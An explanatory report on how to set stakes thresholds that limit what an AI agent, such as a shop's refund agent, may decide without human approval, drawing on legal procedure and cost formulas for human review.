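# Setting stakes thresholds for AI decision authority

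## What a stakes threshold decides

A stakes threshold is a limit on what an AI system may decide without a person's approval. Suppose a shop handles refund requests with an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can operate other software. The agent may refund $40 on its own, but it must ask a member of staff before refunding $4,000. It might be equally sure of both decisions, but the shop has judged that a $4,000 mistake would be too expensive to risk without a person's approval.

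Businesses already write rules of this kind. *Set up two-party approvals*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, explains how an administrator can require approval only for refunds above a chosen amount, and can set separate conditions for staff and AI agents. When an agent's refund triggers the rule, the software holds it until a reviewer approves or denies it, and the request expires if no one approves it within 14 days. The administrator can also block an action outright. By default, every refund an agent starts needs approval, whatever its size, so a shop that wants its agent to pay out $40 without approval has to change the rule.

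### The terms

*Decision authority* is the power to make a decision that takes effect without anyone else's approval. The agent has it over the $40 refund but not over the $4,000 refund, even if it reads the file, drafts the answer and recommends payment, and even if the staff member agrees every time. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, likewise separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to let it go ahead. Nobody at the shop looks at the individual $40 refund, but somebody approved the rule that covers it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions have long delegated this way, by approving rules instead of each action.

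*Stakes* are the loss that follows if a decision is wrong, to the person affected and to others. The likelihood of a mistake is a separate quantity, the error rate. The sum of money involved is only a rough measure of the stakes. If the agent refunds $4,000 to a customer who was owed $3,900, the shop loses $100. If it refuses $40 to someone who needed the money that week, the loss may well exceed $40. Shops write their rules in dollars because software can read the amount from the request but can't read the loss.

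*Reversibility* is the share of that loss that someone can recover after finding the error. If a shop pays out $4,000 by mistake and can get $3,000 back, the reversibility is 75%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes limits on automation in building and defending software, treats reversibility as the most important of five properties of an action, ahead of severity, time pressure, the availability of an independent check and exposure to attackers. Its reason is that "reversibility converts an error into a cost". That is right only if somebody finds the error, because the shop won't recover money it doesn't know it has lost.

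The *stakes threshold* is the level of stakes above which a system is not allowed to decide alone. For this shop, it lies somewhere between $40 and $4,000.

An *autonomy level* is a step on a scale of how much a system may do without human approval. Published scales differ in how many levels they have. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing workspace with three. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it works freely inside the user's project but needs approval for riskier actions. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The refund agent is at the middle level, where someone has to set a stakes threshold to define which actions count as riskier.

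A system *escalates* a case when it hands it to a person. Crossing a stakes threshold is one of several reasons to escalate. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates if its estimated chance of success falls below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* adds repeated failure, such as several failed attempts to understand a customer. So even a $40 refund can go to a staff member if the agent can't work out what the customer is asking for.

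### Capability, permission and oversight

A stakes threshold concerns what an AI system is allowed to do. Arguments about how much to leave to AI systems often conflate this with what a system can do and how closely people monitor it, though the three can vary independently.

One of the most cited measures of AI capability comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs, and reports the length at which each model should succeed with a given probability. METR warns that this measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own. The headline figure is the horizon at 50% success, a rate too low for an agent handling a shop's refunds. METR also gives an 80% horizon, but none at 99%, because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short,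 and a few faulty tasks could swing the result. The measure therefore lacks the high-reliability figures that someone granting decision authority needs.

Agents' capability also varies by task. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed its own research tasks without help. The estimated success rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% for those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Since the rates differ this much within one company, it makes more sense to set an agent's authority separately for each kind of decision.

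People choose what a system is permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that developers can hold an agent's abilities and surroundings fixed and still choose how independently of its user it operates. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day in the background unobserved. Giving the calculator agent that much autonomy is reasonable because a calculator can do so little harm.

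"Autonomy" can mean either permission or capability. The Knight essay uses it for something designers grant, while *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, defines it as an agent's *capacity* to operate without external guidance. A reader of both can easily take "this model is highly autonomous" to mean "this model may act alone". The confusion extends beyond researchers, since Lassiter and Bent also cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when a person had to take over from an agent.

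Some of the pressure to raise thresholds comes from this same step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared METR's estimate for one of Anthropic's models, a horizon of nearly five hours, with how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was only about 42 minutes. Anthropic concluded that people give models less autonomy than they can handle, but cautioned that the two figures are not directly comparable. The gap is probably real, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone has set a threshold too low. A five-hour horizon at even odds of success means the model fails about half the time on tasks of that length, so it can still make sense to supervise an agent closely where its mistakes would be serious.

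Oversight depends on who is watching and what they can still stop. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch and step in when something goes wrong. This seems plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence of close attention. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by declining at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt, so interruptions would rise with automatic approval even if nobody watched more closely. In Anthropic's sample, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which has little to do with errors.

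Anthropic claims more broadly that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without having to approve every action. For the shop, that depends on reversibility, because a manager who watches a feed of completed refunds can correct a wrong one only if she can get the money back.

Requiring approval doesn't guarantee oversight either. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face too many prompts start to click yes by reflex. If the staff member approves each $4,000 refund without opening the file, the agent in practice makes the decision, although the shop's rules give it to a person. A threshold set too low can cause this by sending reviewers too many trivial cases.

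### Two ways to be wrong

The shop loses money when the refund agent grants a refund it should have refused. If the agent refuses one it should have granted, the customer loses the money instead and may stop buying from the shop.

Claimlane's *AI refund decisioning* argues that a denial should clear a higher bar than an approval, because a wrong denial loses a customer. This is the opinion of a vendor that sells software for handling refund claims, and it counts only the shop's losses, but the logic holds for small sums. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests for $40 each and gets 20 wrong. If all 20 are wrongly approved, the shop loses $800. If all 20 are wrongly denied, and each denial drives away a customer who would have brought in $300 of profit (an invented figure), the shop loses $6,000 and 20 people go without money they were owed. The error rate is 2% in both cases, so whether that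 rate is acceptable depends on which kind of error the agent makes.

In other fields, a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal. A wrongly renewed prescription can injure the patient, while a wrongly refused one usually means a delay and a visit to a doctor. This depends on the drug, since some patients cannot safely miss a few days of treatment.

Thresholds in agent software tend to guard against wrongful actions but not wrongful refusals. The events that can trigger a Stripe approval rule are all actions: creating a refund, cancelling a subscription, adding a bank account. Refusing a refund triggers no rule, so an agent could turn down a valid $4,000 claim without the approval system alerting a reviewer. OpenAI's guide similarly gives cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments as examples of actions that call for human oversight. Treating inaction as the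 safe default works well enough for an agent that edits files but badly for one that decides claims, because refusing a claim is also a decision that can cause a loss. To guard against both errors, a shop might let its agent grant a $40 refund alone and send every proposed refusal above some amount to a person.

Customers can complain when the agent wrongly refuses to pay them, but they have no reason to write in when it wrongly pays them. Complaints therefore show mostly wrongful refusals, and not even all of those, since plenty of people will let $40 go.

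### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI agents now finish long tasks unaided. OpenAI's November study, *Research acceleration* (2026), put their October success rate at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure, and METR has marked its horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable since May. Most agent actions are still low-stakes. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million agent actions early in the year, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and close to half of all the actions were software engineering. But AI is also being used in decisions with legal and medical effects.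 A Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award, the binding ruling of a private judge, for overreliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the text contains no obvious blunders. In Utah a chatbot renews prescriptions under a state waiver, and in July its maker expected to drop the doctor's check on each refill soon, as Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*.

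Anyone who sets a threshold, whether for refunds or prescriptions, has to answer four questions. The first is where to put the line, and why at $400, say, rather than $40 or $4,000. The second is how to find out how often the system is wrong, when many of the people it wrongs never complain and those who benefit from its mistakes have no reason to. The third is what a human reviewer adds, if the reviewer may be tired, hurried or inclined to agree with the system. The fourth is how much of a track record the system needs before the line moves, and what should move it back.

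## How law matches procedure to stakes and reversibility

Legal systems have long matched procedure to how much harm a wrong decision would do and whether it could be reversed. A full trial, with lawyers, experts and a right of appeal, catches mistakes that a half-hour hearing misses, but no country can afford one for every unpaid invoice. Legal thresholds differ from a stakes threshold for AI in that a person decides the case on either side of the line, and only the amount of checking changes.

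### Money limits and maximum sentences

England and Wales sort civil claims into tracks, mainly by value. The present four date from October 2023.

| Track | Usual value of the claim | What the parties get |
|---|---|---|
| Small claims | Up to £10,000 | An informal hearing without the strict rules of evidence; the winner recovers little or nothing of a lawyer's bill |
| Fast | £10,000 to £25,000 | A trial of at most one day, with a fixed scale for the legal costs the loser pays |
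| Intermediate | £25,000 to £100,000 | A trial of at most three days, again with fixed costs |
| Multi-track | Above £100,000, or unusually complex | A timetable that the judge sets for the individual case |

The loser of a small claim doesn't have to repay the winner's legal fees. Spending £5,000 on a lawyer to win £2,000 would therefore lose money, which is largely why most people argue small claims themselves.

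The rules make exceptions for some claims where more is at stake than the sum claimed. A personal injury claim generally falls outside the small claims track if the injury is valued at more than £1,500, or £5,000 for most road accidents. A tenant's claim for repairs does so above £1,000. A tenant's claim for harassment or unlawful eviction is normally kept out of the track, however small the sum.

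Judges also count only the disputed part of a claim. If someone sues for £12,000 and the other side admits £8,000, the judge treats the claim as worth £4,000 when choosing a track. The shop's refund rule counts the whole amount. A judge can leave out the admitted part because both sides describe the dispute before she picks a track. She can also move a case to a higher track if it is complicated or matters to people outside it.

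Criminal courts match procedure to the possible penalty instead of the sum claimed. In the United States, the constitutional right to a jury generally applies when the legislature has set a maximum sentence of more than six months in prison for the offence, even if the defendant is likely to get a fine. In England, magistrates, most of them volunteers without law degrees, try the least serious offences, juries try the most serious, and either can try a middle group. Magistrates send a case in that group to the higher court if their sentencing powers seem too limited for it.

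The government raised the longest sentence magistrates could give for a single offence from six months to 12 in May 2022, cut it back to six in March 2023, and raised it to 12 again in November 2024. Its stated reasons were the queue of cases waiting for a jury and the shortage of prison places. The limit changed because the burden of using the fuller procedure had changed, not because magistrates had become more or less accurate. That is a legitimate reason to move a limit, but a different one from an improvement in magistrates' record.

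### How sure a court must be

A legal system can also keep the same judge and change how sure she must be. American courts use three main standards of proof. In an ordinary dispute over money, the claimant must show that their version is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The "clear and convincing" evidence standard lies between the two.

Standards of proof reflect a comparison of the two possible mistakes. If a court wrongly orders one company to pay another £50,000, one side loses what the other gains, and there is no general reason to prefer an error in either direction. Convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, so the prosecution must meet a higher standard. The US Supreme Court has required an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, before a state can confine someone to a mental hospital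 (Addington v. Texas, 1979) or permanently end a parent's rights over a child (Santosky v. Kramer, 1982). In Addington, it rejected the criminal standard because psychiatry is too uncertain to meet it reliably, and because a severely ill person who goes untreated when the state falls short of it also suffers.

With the same evidence, a jury held to a higher standard of proof convicts fewer innocent people but acquits more guilty ones. Only better evidence or better judgement reduces both errors. Raising the standard therefore makes sense when one error is clearly worse than the other, and comparing how bad they are can also yield a numerical threshold.

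Adjusting the standard of proof helps much less when an error in either direction would be grave. Re B (2008) concerned an allegation that a man had sexually abused a child. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the ordinary civil standard applied, however serious the allegation. A false finding could break up a family and a missed one could leave children with an abuser, so the gravity of the case was no reason to make the allegation harder or easier to prove. High stakes on both sides justify a more careful inquiry under the same standard.

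### A hearing before or after

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare payments count as property in this sense and that officials must offer recipients a hearing before stopping the payments. Recipients could bring a lawyer, speak in person and question hostile witnesses. An impartial official then had to decide based only on evidence from the hearing and give reasons.

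The Court's main reason was that stopping welfare during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that people who must spend their days looking for food and shelter are in a poor position to fight a welfare office (Parkin 2012, *Adaptable Due Process*).

Six years later, Justice Powell (1976) wrote for the majority in *Mathews v. Eldridge* that people on disability benefits had no right to the same early hearing. George Eldridge had received benefits since June 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 the state agency that monitored his case sent him a questionnaire. He answered that he was no better and named his doctors. The agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then told him in writing that it had provisionally decided his disability had ended in May. It gave its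 reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability.

His benefits stopped after July. He could have asked the agency to reconsider, and after that he had a right to a full hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who decides disputes inside an agency. He sued instead, on the ground that the hearing should have come first. Two lower courts agreed with him, and the Supreme Court reversed them. To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, Powell wrote, a court should weigh three things:

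1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away wrongly, and how much any extra safeguard would probably reduce the risk;
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the extra safeguard would consume.

In this report's terms, these are roughly the stakes for the person, the error rate together with what a further check would add, and the cost of that check.

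In Powell's view, the private interest at stake was only Eldridge's uninterrupted income while his case was decided, because he would receive full back pay if he won. That interest was weaker than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits don't depend on financial need. A disabled worker might have savings, a working spouse or a private pension, and could turn to other public aid if the family's income fell below subsistence.

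Powell conceded that the contrast could be overstated. People waited more than a year between losing benefits and getting a decision after a hearing, and someone too disabled to work could hardly take a temporary job. In 1965, the median income of a disabled worker's family was $2,836 and its median liquid assets were $940, about four months of that income. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that the bank had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, a creditor had repossessed their furniture, and the couple and their children had slept in one bed.

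The dissent was stronger on this point, because a family that has lost its house doesn't get it back when it receives back pay. The majority came close to measuring how much of the payment the government could restore, rather than how much of the family's loss.

Powell reasoned that a hearing would do less to reduce the risk of error in disability cases than in welfare cases. Welfare cases often depended on whether an official believed someone, and many recipients couldn't write well enough to argue on paper. Disability cases depended mostly on doctors' reports, which a specialist can assess as well by reading as by listening. Eldridge had also seen a summary of the evidence and had a chance to answer it before his benefits were cut off.

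Kubitschek disputes this in *A Re-Evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings* (1989). She had represented hundreds of disability claimants and was not neutral, but her examples are persuasive. Doctors can't measure pain, and the same injury can disable one person and not another. A physician rarely witnesses an epileptic seizure, while relatives may see them every week. In such cases the best evidence comes from claimants and their relatives, and a questionnaire is a poor way to get it.

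The government's interest is in avoiding the cost of hearings and of paying ineligible people while they wait. Powell expected nearly everyone to ask for a hearing if benefits continued until it took place. He also doubted that the government would recover much of what it overpaid, whereas it could repay a worker it had wrongly cut off. Overpayments were therefore harder to reverse. A stakes threshold for payments has the same asymmetry, which favours whoever holds the money during the dispute.

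Powell wrote that procedural rules are shaped by the risk of error in "the generality of cases", not in rare exceptions. Kubitschek reads the test as more flexible. She suggests that suspending a driver's licence might call for more procedure if the driver is a kidney patient who lives far from public transport and needs dialysis several times a week. Her example shows a danger in any rule that sorts decisions by type. Most people can manage without a licence for a month, but the same suspension could kill a patient who can't get to dialysis.

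### The reversal figures

In Mathews, the groups supporting Eldridge pointed out that claimants who appealed after losing at reconsideration won 58.6% of the time. The government preferred a figure of 3.3%, which Powell's main text describes as the overall reversal rate.

His own footnote gives a different overall rate, 12.2%, which counts reversals at every stage as a share of all denials of benefits, appealed or not. About three-quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, the first and quickest stage, where the median wait was two months. The 3.3% figure leaves them out, so it excludes people whom the agency cut off and then agreed it should have kept paying. These were also mistakes, though they did less harm than the ones that lasted a year.

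Powell treated the numbers as relevant but refused to let them settle the case. His reason was that a claimant could add new evidence at any stage. In 30% to 40% of appealed cases in fiscal 1973, the agency had arranged a fresh medical examination. A reversal might therefore mean only that the file had changed, and that the first decision had been reasonable on the evidence available at the time. (Reversal rates also leave out everyone who was wrongly refused and gave up.)

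His caution about the statistics was justified, but his explanation helps Eldridge. If new evidence at the later stages changed so many outcomes, an earlier hearing might have brought out that evidence before the money stopped. Kubitschek similarly points out that a disability hearing exists partly to gather facts, and that the judge has a duty to look for them. When a file is incomplete, someone can lose a year's income even if the agency reads the file correctly.

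Congress eventually sided with Eldridge on the practical question. According to Kubitschek, a 1983 law let disability recipients keep their payments until an administrative law judge had ruled. The law was temporary, but Congress extended it three times and made it permanent in 1990. This was consistent with the Court's decision, which set only the minimum the Constitution requires, but Congress thought it too harmful to make recipients wait for a ruling without payments.

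### Harm that no later ruling can undo

The Mathews majority could allow a hearing after Eldridge's benefits stopped because the government could pay him back. Courts apply other rules to losses that later payment cannot compensate for.

A preliminary injunction is a court order that requires someone to do something, or stop doing it, until trial. The judge has to decide early, on thin evidence, and may be wrong. Since Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), a claimant in the US federal courts has had to show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours her and that the order would serve the public interest. Irreparable harm means harm that winning at trial wouldn't cure. Harm that money would cure usually doesn't qualify, because the claimant can be compensated after the trial.

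Judge Richard Posner put the core of this into a formula in American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products (1986), a dispute over a distributor's contract to sell surgical staplers. A court should grant the injunction if

P × (harm to the claimant if the court refuses) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant if the court grants it)

where P is the probability that the claimant will win at trial. The left side is the expected cost of wrongly refusing, and the right side is the expected cost of wrongly granting. Each harm includes only what the final judgment can't repair.

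Suppose a supplier is about to cut off a shop. The shop has a 40% chance of winning at trial and would lose $100,000 before then, none of it recoverable. An order to keep supplying would cost the supplier $50,000. The left side of the formula is 40% of $100,000, or $40,000, and the right side is 60% of $50,000, or $30,000, so the formula favours an injunction even though the shop will probably lose at trial. If a court could later award the shop $70,000 in damages, with everything else unchanged, only $30,000 of its loss would be irreparable. The left side would then fall to $12,000, and the formula would favour refusing the injunction.

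The supplier's loss can become reversible too. Federal courts normally require the claimant to put up security, which pays the defendant if the injunction proves wrongful. If the security would cover $40,000 of the supplier's $50,000, the right side drops to $6,000 and the answer changes again. Anyone setting a stakes threshold can likewise require a deposit, an insurance policy or a guaranteed refund, which lets a system decide larger cases alone even if it is no more accurate.

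Judge Swygert, dissenting in the stapler case, thought that equations gave a false air of precision to what judges had always done by weighing circumstances. He was right that nobody knows P to two decimal places. Posner answered that the formula only made explicit what judges already did, and an explicit guess can at least be challenged. The formula also adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them, an objection that Cohen raises about cost-benefit reasoning generally in *Posnerian Jurisprudence and Economic Analysis of Law* (1985). The usual justification is that the winners *could* compensate the losers, but often they don't. Security for a wrongful injunction is one of the few places where the law makes the winners pay. The Supreme Court's test also limits the formula today, because a claimant with a 40% chance may fail to show that she is likely to win, and the court then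 never weighs the harms.

Courts apply a similar test when deciding whether to grant a stay pending appeal, which suspends an order while a higher court reviews it. The leading case, Nken v. Holder (2009), concerned a man fighting deportation to Cameroon. The Court held that deportation is not automatically irreparable, because a person can continue the appeal from abroad, and relied on the government's assurance that it helped those who won to return. In 2012 the government wrote to the Court that its process for bringing people back had not been as consistently effective as its brief had implied. The Court had judged reversibility by the government's description of its procedure, but it is more useful to judge any such procedure by how many people have actually got back what they lost.

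Execution is the extreme case of a high-stakes, irreversible decision. Kubitschek notes that the Supreme Court has always required a judicial trial before the government may take a life, while it accepts much less for property. In Woodson v. North Carolina (1976), the Court also struck down a mandatory death penalty, reasoning that death differs so much from any prison term that the choice of sentence must be more reliable. A capital case now has a separate sentencing hearing, and a jury must find at least one aggravating fact, such as murder for hire, before a death sentence is possible. Most states with the death penalty also provide an automatic appeal.

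Prisoners sentenced to death often wait two decades to be executed. Much of that delay is a failure of the courts, and an innocent prisoner can never get those years back. But the delay also gives lawyers time to look for mistakes while the execution can still be prevented. Delaying the irreversible step also works at much lower stakes. An AI agent that decides to delete a customer's account can close it today and erase the data in 30 days, which gives a person time to reverse the decision.

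### What the balance leaves out

Within months of the ruling, the law professor Jerry Mashaw objected that the Court's view of procedure was too narrow. His paper *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976) complained that the Court had attended to technique and neglected value. The Court assumed that hearings exist only to make decisions accurate, so it counted only the costs and benefits of accuracy.

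He had three other values in mind, and a procedure with a low average error rate can fail on all of them. The first is dignity, since an official who stops someone's income without meeting him treats him as a file. The second is participation. Frank Michelman, whom Parkin quotes, observed that people may want to take part in a decision about themselves even when they lose and their arguments change nothing. The third is equality. In a system with thousands of officials, similar cases ought to get similar attention, and the rules of evidence shouldn't undervalue the kind of proof that one group of claimants tends to have.

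If accuracy is the only purpose of a hearing, an AI system that errs less often than the officials it replaces removes most of the case for holding one. If Mashaw is right that people also have a claim to an answer from someone who has listened to them, better accuracy doesn't satisfy that claim. The claim is very weak for a $40 refund and strong for custody of a child. Disability benefits are closer to custody, because the decision labels a person as able or unable to support himself.

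Other critics doubted that courts could apply the test properly. Mashaw thought it required information nobody has, since no court knows how many errors a given safeguard would prevent. Laurence Tribe, another law professor, thought it too easy to manipulate, because a judge who wants a cheap procedure can adjust the weights to justify one. The same objection applies to Posner's formula and to any threshold based on estimated costs. Publishing the estimates partly addresses this problem, because critics can then dispute a particular number.

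The main reply to Mashaw is that procedure costs money and other people pay for it. Powell argued that because a benefits budget is limited, what an agency spends on protecting people who probably don't qualify "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving". Cass (1986), in *Due Process in the Administrative State*, a review of Mashaw's later book of that name, adds that a claim to respectful treatment competes with other people's claims to respect, including those of the voters who chose how the programme should run. Someone still has to balance these claims, and the principle of dignity doesn't determine how to weigh them. Cass reports that Mashaw conceded this and offered no algorithm for settling such disputes.

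Some of the best evidence for the reply comes from Mashaw himself. In a passage that Parkin quotes, he describes what states did after Goldberg, when welfare rolls were growing fast and legislatures wouldn't pay for more hearings. Agencies slowed the first decision on each application. They replaced caseworkers' judgement with mechanical criteria that were easier to defend, and then replaced professional staff with cheaper ones. Because hearings supposedly protected claimants, internal audits concentrated on overpayments and ignored people who had received too little. This is a historical account without measurements, and the legislatures deserve at least as much blame as the Court. Still, it shows how agencies can use a safeguard against one kind of error as an excuse to stop looking for that error elsewhere.

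A right to a hearing also helps only those who use it. According to Joel Handler, another of the scholars Parkin surveys, a person must first realise that the agency has wronged them, know that a remedy exists, have the means to pursue it and think it worth the trouble. In 1964, about 500,000 people in New York City were on welfare, and they brought 15 appeals. Across New York State, hearings rose from 188 that year to 4,233 in 1967, after welfare-rights organisers made requesting them part of their campaign. The increase surely came from people learning about hearings and getting help to request them, rather than from the agency making far more mistakes. People without that help are likely to be the ones with the most to lose.

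Judge Henry Friendly criticized Goldberg for imposing too much of one procedure. He argued that by requiring something close to a trial, the Court stopped agencies from trying alternatives, such as having an official investigate the case instead of waiting for two sides to argue it. This criticism seems right, though limited. Requiring a person to click "approve" on every large refund has the same weakness, because it fixes the form of the check regardless of whether the check finds anything.

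### When an adequate procedure stops being adequate

Every term in the Mathews balance can change. New technology can make a safeguard cheap or an error more common, and the agency can change its own rules. Parkin argues that a constitutional procedure can therefore become unconstitutional, and illustrates this with three lawsuits over frozen bank accounts in New York.

In July 1983 Cynthia McCahey, a mother of three, found that a creditor had frozen her account. The account held only welfare money, which state law protected from creditors. It took her four and a half months to get the money back, during which she fell behind on the rent and cut down on food. A federal appeals court applied the Mathews balance in 1985 and upheld the procedure, partly because debtors warned in advance might hide their assets. At that time banks would also have had to trace paper cheques to find out whose money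 was exempt.

By 2000, when a creditor froze the account of a man called Bernie Huggins, the government was paying disability benefits electronically with a tag that identified them. A bank could see at once that the money was exempt. Huggins argued that this changed the balance. The trial judge saw the force of the point but held that the 1985 ruling bound him, and Huggins died before his appeal. Dennis Mayers then brought virtually the same case in the same courthouse, and a different judge weighed the factors again. In 2005 that judge concluded that checking for exempt money would now cost a negligible amount and that the old procedure no longer sufficed. (Parkin was one of the lawyers on Mayers's side.)

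Kubitschek describes how officials' conduct changed after the Mathews ruling, in which the majority had given weight to the good faith of those who ran the disability programme. Within months, the Social Security Administration told its administrative law judges not to treat appeals court decisions as binding in later cases. In June 1976 it quietly changed the test for stopping benefits. It had previously needed medical evidence that a recipient had improved, but now recipients had to prove their disability again at each review. Over the next eight years, the procedure the Court had approved looked much the same, but the decisions it produced got worse. Appeals courts across the country rejected the new test, claimants filed class actions in 30 states, and Congress restored the old test in 1984.

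Parkin thinks automation is one reason to reconsider Goldberg itself. In 1970, welfare offices had caseworkers who could explain a decision. By 2012, the right to a hearing was the same but protected recipients less. Many offices relied on automated eligibility checks whose mistakes were hard to contest, more recipients had jobs they might lose by attending a hearing, and fewer could get a free lawyer.

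No one was responsible for noticing any of this. Apart from the Huggins and Mayers rulings, Parkin found no cases since Mathews in which a court had considered whether changed circumstances had made an approved procedure inadequate. Even after its ruling, the Mayers case was still going in November 2008, when New York passed a law that in effect stopped banks from freezing accounts that held only exempt money. That was 25 years after a creditor froze McCahey's account.

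## Calculating where the threshold should lie

The Mathews test lists what to weigh before adding a safeguard, but it doesn't specify how much of an official's time is worth spending to prevent a given loss to a person. For routine decisions such as the shop's refunds, simple arithmetic can provide that figure.

### The price of catching an error

Suppose, using invented figures, that the refund agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong, a staff member who reviews them catches and corrects 60% of the errors, and each review costs $6 of her time. Reviewing 1,000 decisions then costs $6,000. The agent makes about 20 errors in those decisions and she catches about 12, so the shop pays about $500 for each error she catches. Review is worth paying for only if an uncaught error would cost the shop more than that.

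In symbols, let p be the error rate, q the catch rate, L the loss from an error and k the cost of one review. Review saves p × q × L on the average decision, so it pays when

p × q × L > k

The stakes threshold, L*, is the loss at which the two sides are equal:

L* = k / (p × q) = $6 / (0.02 × 0.60) = $500

The agent should decide alone when less than $500 is at stake. Some of these decisions will be wrong, but finding the mistakes would cost more than the mistakes themselves.

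The shop has to convert L into a refund amount for the approval rule. If a wrong refund typically loses a quarter of the amount paid, a $500 loss corresponds to a $2,000 refund, so the rule should use $2,000. The shop should also base the error rate on decisions near the threshold. If the agent gets 5% of large claims wrong because they are more complicated, L falls to $200 for those claims.

Halving the error rate doubles the threshold to $1,000, but so does halving the catch rate. A high threshold can therefore mean that the agent makes few errors or that the reviewer misses many of them. If the reviewer is the problem, the shop is wasting money on her reviews, but it should look for a better check before it hands more decisions to the agent.

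*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The rule compares the chance of error before and after review, so a review that doesn't reduce errors is never worth paying for. In the shop, review cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.8%, so a $6 review is worth paying for once an error costs more than $500.

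### Adding appeals

An error that somebody later corrects does less lasting harm. Let u be the share of wronged people who appeal, v the chance that an appeal corrects the error, and r the share of the loss that the correction restores. The lasting loss is then

L × (1 − u × v × r)

and the threshold becomes

L* = k / (p × q × (1 − u × v × r))

Suppose appeals correct 80% of the errors that reach them and restore the whole loss, so that v is 80% and r is 1.

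| Wronged people who appeal | Lasting loss from a $1,000 error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $920 | $543 |
| 50% | $600 | $833 |
| 90% | $280 | $1,786 |

Every row describes a decision that is fully reversible on paper. When only one wronged person in ten appeals, the right to a full refund raises the threshold only $43 above the $500 that applies when nobody appeals. An operator that wants its system to decide larger cases alone can partly justify this by making appeals easy to find and use. If an operator points to a lack of complaints, the cause may be a low u, which is a reason for a lower threshold.

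The Mathews majority relied on full back pay, which in effect set r at 1. If back pay covers only half of a family's loss, the threshold at 90% uptake falls from $1,786 to $781.

Customers seldom report wrongful payments, so u is close to zero for these payments and the threshold stays near $500, even if the shop could get the money back by asking.

### What the formula omits

The formula leaves out delay. If each reviewed customer waits a day for an answer and that wait costs her $3, a review costs $9 in total, and the threshold rises to $750. The delay also depends on how many cases the shop sends for review. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of offices in which people check AI drafts, includes in the cost of each minute of checking the extra waiting it causes for everything else in the queue. Lowering the threshold therefore makes every review more expensive, which is a reason to lower it less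 than the simple formula implies.

If each appeal also costs the shop $50, catching an error early may avoid that cost as well as a loss. At 90% uptake, the threshold therefore falls from $1,786 to $1,625.

Reviewers also spoil correct decisions, and this omission can matter most. Suppose the staff member wrongly changes 1% of the decisions that the agent got right, and that her errors are as costly as the agent's. In 1,000 decisions she corrects 12 errors and creates about 10, which raises the threshold from $500 to about $2,700. If she spoils more than about 1.2% of correct decisions, her reviews do net harm at any stakes. A more accurate system gives her more correct decisions to spoil for each error she could catch. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, counts the reviewer's own misses and false alarms as part of the cost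 of review.

Finally, the formula treats each error as separate, but one error can lead to others. An agent that misreads a customer's account may go on to refuse her refund, close her file and send her a warning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a model in which harm per action grows with the share of actions nobody reviews. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing. If they do, it can be worth reviewing some actions even when the harm from each is less than the cost of a review. In the book's example, where the harm is a third of the review cost, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

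### How sure the system must be

A fixed threshold treats two $400 refunds alike even if the agent is nearly certain about one and guessing at the other. If the agent can estimate its chance of being right in each case, the shop can require more certainty as the stakes rise.

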